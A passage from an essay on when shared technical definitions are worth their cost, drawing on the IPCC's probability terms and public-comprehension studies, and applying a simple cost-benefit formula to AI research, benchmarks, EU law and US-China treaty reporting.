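Their vocabulary did not stop the subject from developing. The 1992 version added security and deliberate malicious faults, and a later one added faults that people introduce deliberately but without malice. This is evidence against the strongest fears about early standardisation, although it helped that the same community kept revising its own work. There is little evidence of practical benefits. The University of Maryland's repository has recorded 15,786 downloads of a copy of the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which suggests that people find it worth consulting, but not that it helps them build more reliable computers.

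The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its terms for probability with numbers. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "unlikely" means below 33%. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how the panel developed this system over several reports. At first, only one of its three working groups used formal uncertainty language. Later, each group could choose its own approach. The panel adopted common guidance after an outside review in 2010.

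The system has made the authors' judgements more consistent, though not completely, and easier to trace back to the evidence. According to Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, the panel had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that its authors applied it unevenly and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

Readers have had more trouble with the IPCC's probability terms. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu (2016) in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One group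 misread the words even though they could consult the official table of definitions. A second group saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and came significantly closer to the intended meaning.

Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. When researchers derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian answers, only about 40% of interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of this improvement came from widening the narrow official ranges for the extreme terms, since a wider range includes more answers.

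An official term can mislead people even when they understand the probability it stands for. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants took both "unlikely", which the IPCC recommends, and "there is a small possibility" to mean a probability of roughly 20%. But 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Participants imagined a round-table discussion, which may have encouraged them to think of disagreement, although a later experiment with newspaper headlines also found that "unlikely" made the scientific consensus seem weaker.

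The system also burdens authors, who spend countless unpaid hours choosing the approved words, according to *Uncertainty*, the chapter on the IPCC. During the approval of a 2021 report, Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly used the system to slow proceedings, for example by objecting that "dominant" was not an official term. Research that doesn't fit the scales, such as some work in anthropology, is less likely to appear among the key findings.

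Both engineers and the public encounter AI's terms. Engineers could learn a specialised meaning of "robust", as an earlier generation learned specialised meanings of "fault" and "failure". But patients and voters already have a meaning for "safe", and a definition in an appendix probably won't replace it.

### When a definition is worth its cost

A definition is worth agreeing on when it prevents more loss than it causes:

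N × r × L > C + F.

Here N is the number of decisions that depend on the term, r is how much agreeing on a definition reduces the share of those decisions that go wrong, and L is the average loss from a wrong decision. C is the resources spent on reaching agreement, and F is the expected loss from settling on the wrong definition.

Suppose three researchers are trying to find out why a classifier fails at a new hospital. If a shared definition would reduce each one's chance of a misunderstanding by five percentage points, and a misunderstanding wastes two weeks, the expected saving is 3 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 weeks, or a day and a half. Forming a committee to agree on the definition would not be worthwhile. The researchers also don't yet know whether the problem is in the scanner, the patients or the lighting, so any general definition of "distribution shift" might leave out the cause. They should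 describe exactly what they changed and measured, which takes a few minutes, and leave the wider concept open.

A benchmark is different because many people rely on it. If 500 teams use one, the same assumptions give a saving of 500 × 0.05 × 2 = 50 weeks. If five people each spent four weeks on the definition, the net saving would be 30 weeks, before allowing for the chance that they choose badly. That risk is modest because they can release a corrected version, provided they number the versions so that nobody compares old scores with new ones. They need a name that matches what the benchmark measures and a scoring rule that others can apply, but the whole field doesn't have to accept their definition.

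For a law, L can be very large, since a vague term may lead to an unfair fine or let a dangerous product stay on sale. F is large too, because parliaments amend laws slowly. This favours the EU's approach of leaving test methods and thresholds to standards, as long as the law itself defines the covered uses and the main duties. Because standards can be late, as they were in the EU, lawmakers could include a simple temporary test in the law. For example, a supplier might have to report a diagnostic system's accuracy separately for every hospital where it has tested the system.

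A treaty may govern few decisions, but each can be enormously important. The parties may look for loopholes, there may be no court to resolve a dispute, and correcting a mistake usually requires every party's consent. Translation is another difficulty. *Lost in Translation?* reports two studies in which Chinese members of the public gave interpretations further from the IPCC's intended meanings than British ones did. Diplomats would probably do better because they have lawyers and professional translators, but they could still use Budescu's remedy of putting numbers beside important words.

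Treaty drafters should therefore define only a few events, all of which both sides can observe. For the US-China channel, these might include an AI system entering a power station's control network without authorisation, or a military system firing without an order. The two governments could agree to report such events within 24 hours even if they still disagree about what makes an AI system safe.
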